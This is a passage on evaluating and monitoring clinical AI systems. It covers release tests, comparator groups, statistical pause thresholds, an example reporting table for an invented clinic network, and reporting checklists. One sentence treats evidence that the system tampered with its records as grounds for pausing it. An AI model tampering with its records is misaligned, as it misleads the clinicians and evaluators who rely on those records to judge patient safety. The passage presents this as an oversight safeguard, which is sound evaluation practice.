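1. On past cases that nobody used to train or choose it, it does at least as well as the comparator, counting the cases it refused.
2. Consistency checks, including a deliberate search for contradictions, leave no serious contradiction unexplained.
3. Experts who have themselves answered seed questions review a sample of its answers, and the evaluator investigates each specific objection.
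4. For any failure that people couldn't recover from, a safety case explains why it won't happen, and reviewers who didn't write it have looked for flaws.

After release, the evaluator should collect evidence that the tests couldn't provide. Some users should continue with the comparator. For a random sample of cases, experts should record their verdicts before the results arrive. The evaluator should then count how often the experts and the system were each right when they disagreed, and use those counts to update the 30% and 80% rates for the current system.

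Withdrawing a system should require less proof than releasing it, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than leaving a harmful system in use. Suppose 5,000 patients are treated with the system and 5,000 without it, and treatment normally fails for 2%, or about 100 in each group. The plan might require a pause if the group treated with the system has at least 21 more failures. A single check would then trigger a pause by chance about 7% of the time if the system were harmless, and about 97% of the time if it had raised the failure rate to 3%.

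Some events should trigger a pause on their own. One is a type of failure that the safety case put at one in a million but that happens within the first 10,000 cases. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be only about 1%. The evaluator should also pause the system if evidence emerges that the system tampered with its records, or if enough results are missing to hide a serious rise in failures. A new version has to pass the release tests again.

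The published report should contain enough detail for outsiders to judge a conflict themselves. The examples below are for an invented clinic network.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and dates | Version 3.2, used from 10 May to 8 August |
| Settings | Extended reasoning on, no web search, instructions published in full |
| Comparator | Clinicians without the system, in the same clinics and weeks |
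| Follow-up | 14 days for every patient, two years for a random tenth |
| Missing results | 300 of 10,000 patients not reached; the failure rate is 2% if all of them recovered and 5% if none did |
| Disagreements | Experts objected to 310 of 1,000 sampled plans; treatment failed for 9 of those patients and 11 of the other 690 |
| Human involvement | How often clinicians changed or ignored the advice |

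Researchers often omit even simple details about the AI they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor's Frontier Lag audit found that only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models said whether the reasoning mode was on. Reporting standards already exist for clinical trials of AI (CONSORT-AI) and for early tests of clinical decision tools (DECIDE-AI). Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for the more common studies that simply try a named model on a task. If evaluators also publish the experts' verdicts and the results for each case, with patients' details removed, others can use those cases to score their own experts.
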